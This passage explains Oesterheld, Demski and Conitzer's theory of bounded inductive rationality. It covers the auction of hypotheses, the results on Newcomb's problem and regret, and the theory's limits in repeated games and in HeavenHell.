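*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a weaker standard that an agent with limited computing power can meet. The agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each one, she picks an option and gets a reward between 0 and 1, but never learns what reward the other options would have given. She can consult many *hypotheses*, which are programs that each output a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it.

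The agent also estimates her reward each time, and in the long run her estimates must not be too high on average. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than she estimates, she can go on rejecting it only if she keeps testing the choices it recommends and if the total by which the rewards fall short of its predictions grows without limit.

She can meet this standard by holding an auction for each decision. Each hypothesis has a budget and bids the reward it promises, or its whole budget if that is less. The highest bidder picks the option, pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Each hypothesis also gets an allowance in every round, so that it can eventually bid again. For example, hypothesis number i could get 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances then add up without limit over time, but the total given to all hypotheses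 shrinks each round and is less than 0.02 in round 100.

Suppose that every problem in the series has an option guaranteed to pay at least some amount, and that the agent can easily identify both the option and the amount. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that she then earns at least that much on average in the long run. A hypothesis that recommends this option and estimates its payoff at exactly the guaranteed amount never overestimates, so she can reject it only finitely often. She therefore learns to one-box if she faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly. She also learns to value a bet on a remote digit of π at its average payoff if she can't predict such digits.

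One of their examples resembles Skalse's two boxes. The first option always pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program takes the first option and 0 if it doesn't. The agent learns to take the first option almost every time, because the second never pays when she takes it. A rival facing the same offer, whose payoffs still depend on the agent's program, could take the second option and get 1. So the agent gets what the theory guarantees but doesn't dominate.

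Many theories of learning instead ask agents to minimize *regret*, the difference between what they got and what the best option would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard because it can require an agent to earn as little as possible. In a version of Newcomb's problem, option 1 pays 0.25 plus half the probability that the agent takes option 1, and option 2 pays a quarter of that probability more than option 1 does. An agent who always takes option 1 gets 0.75 but could have had 1, so her regret is 0.25. If she always takes option 2, she gets only 0.25 but has no regret, because both options then pay the same. A causal decision theorist may reply that an agent who always takes option 2 never chooses the worse option.

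Like Legg's predictors, the agent has to be more powerful than the programs she deals with. If a hypothesis could compute her choice in the time allowed, it could always recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and she would never test it because she would never follow its recommendation. But she needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes.

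When two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly, they can learn to cooperate, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will. It also guarantees nothing about any particular round, so it gives no guidance to someone who faces Newcomb's problem only once. And it covers only the reward in the current round, not how an act affects later ones. If an agent goes the wrong way in HeavenHell, the sure amount is zero in every round after that, so she meets the standard even though she earns nothing.
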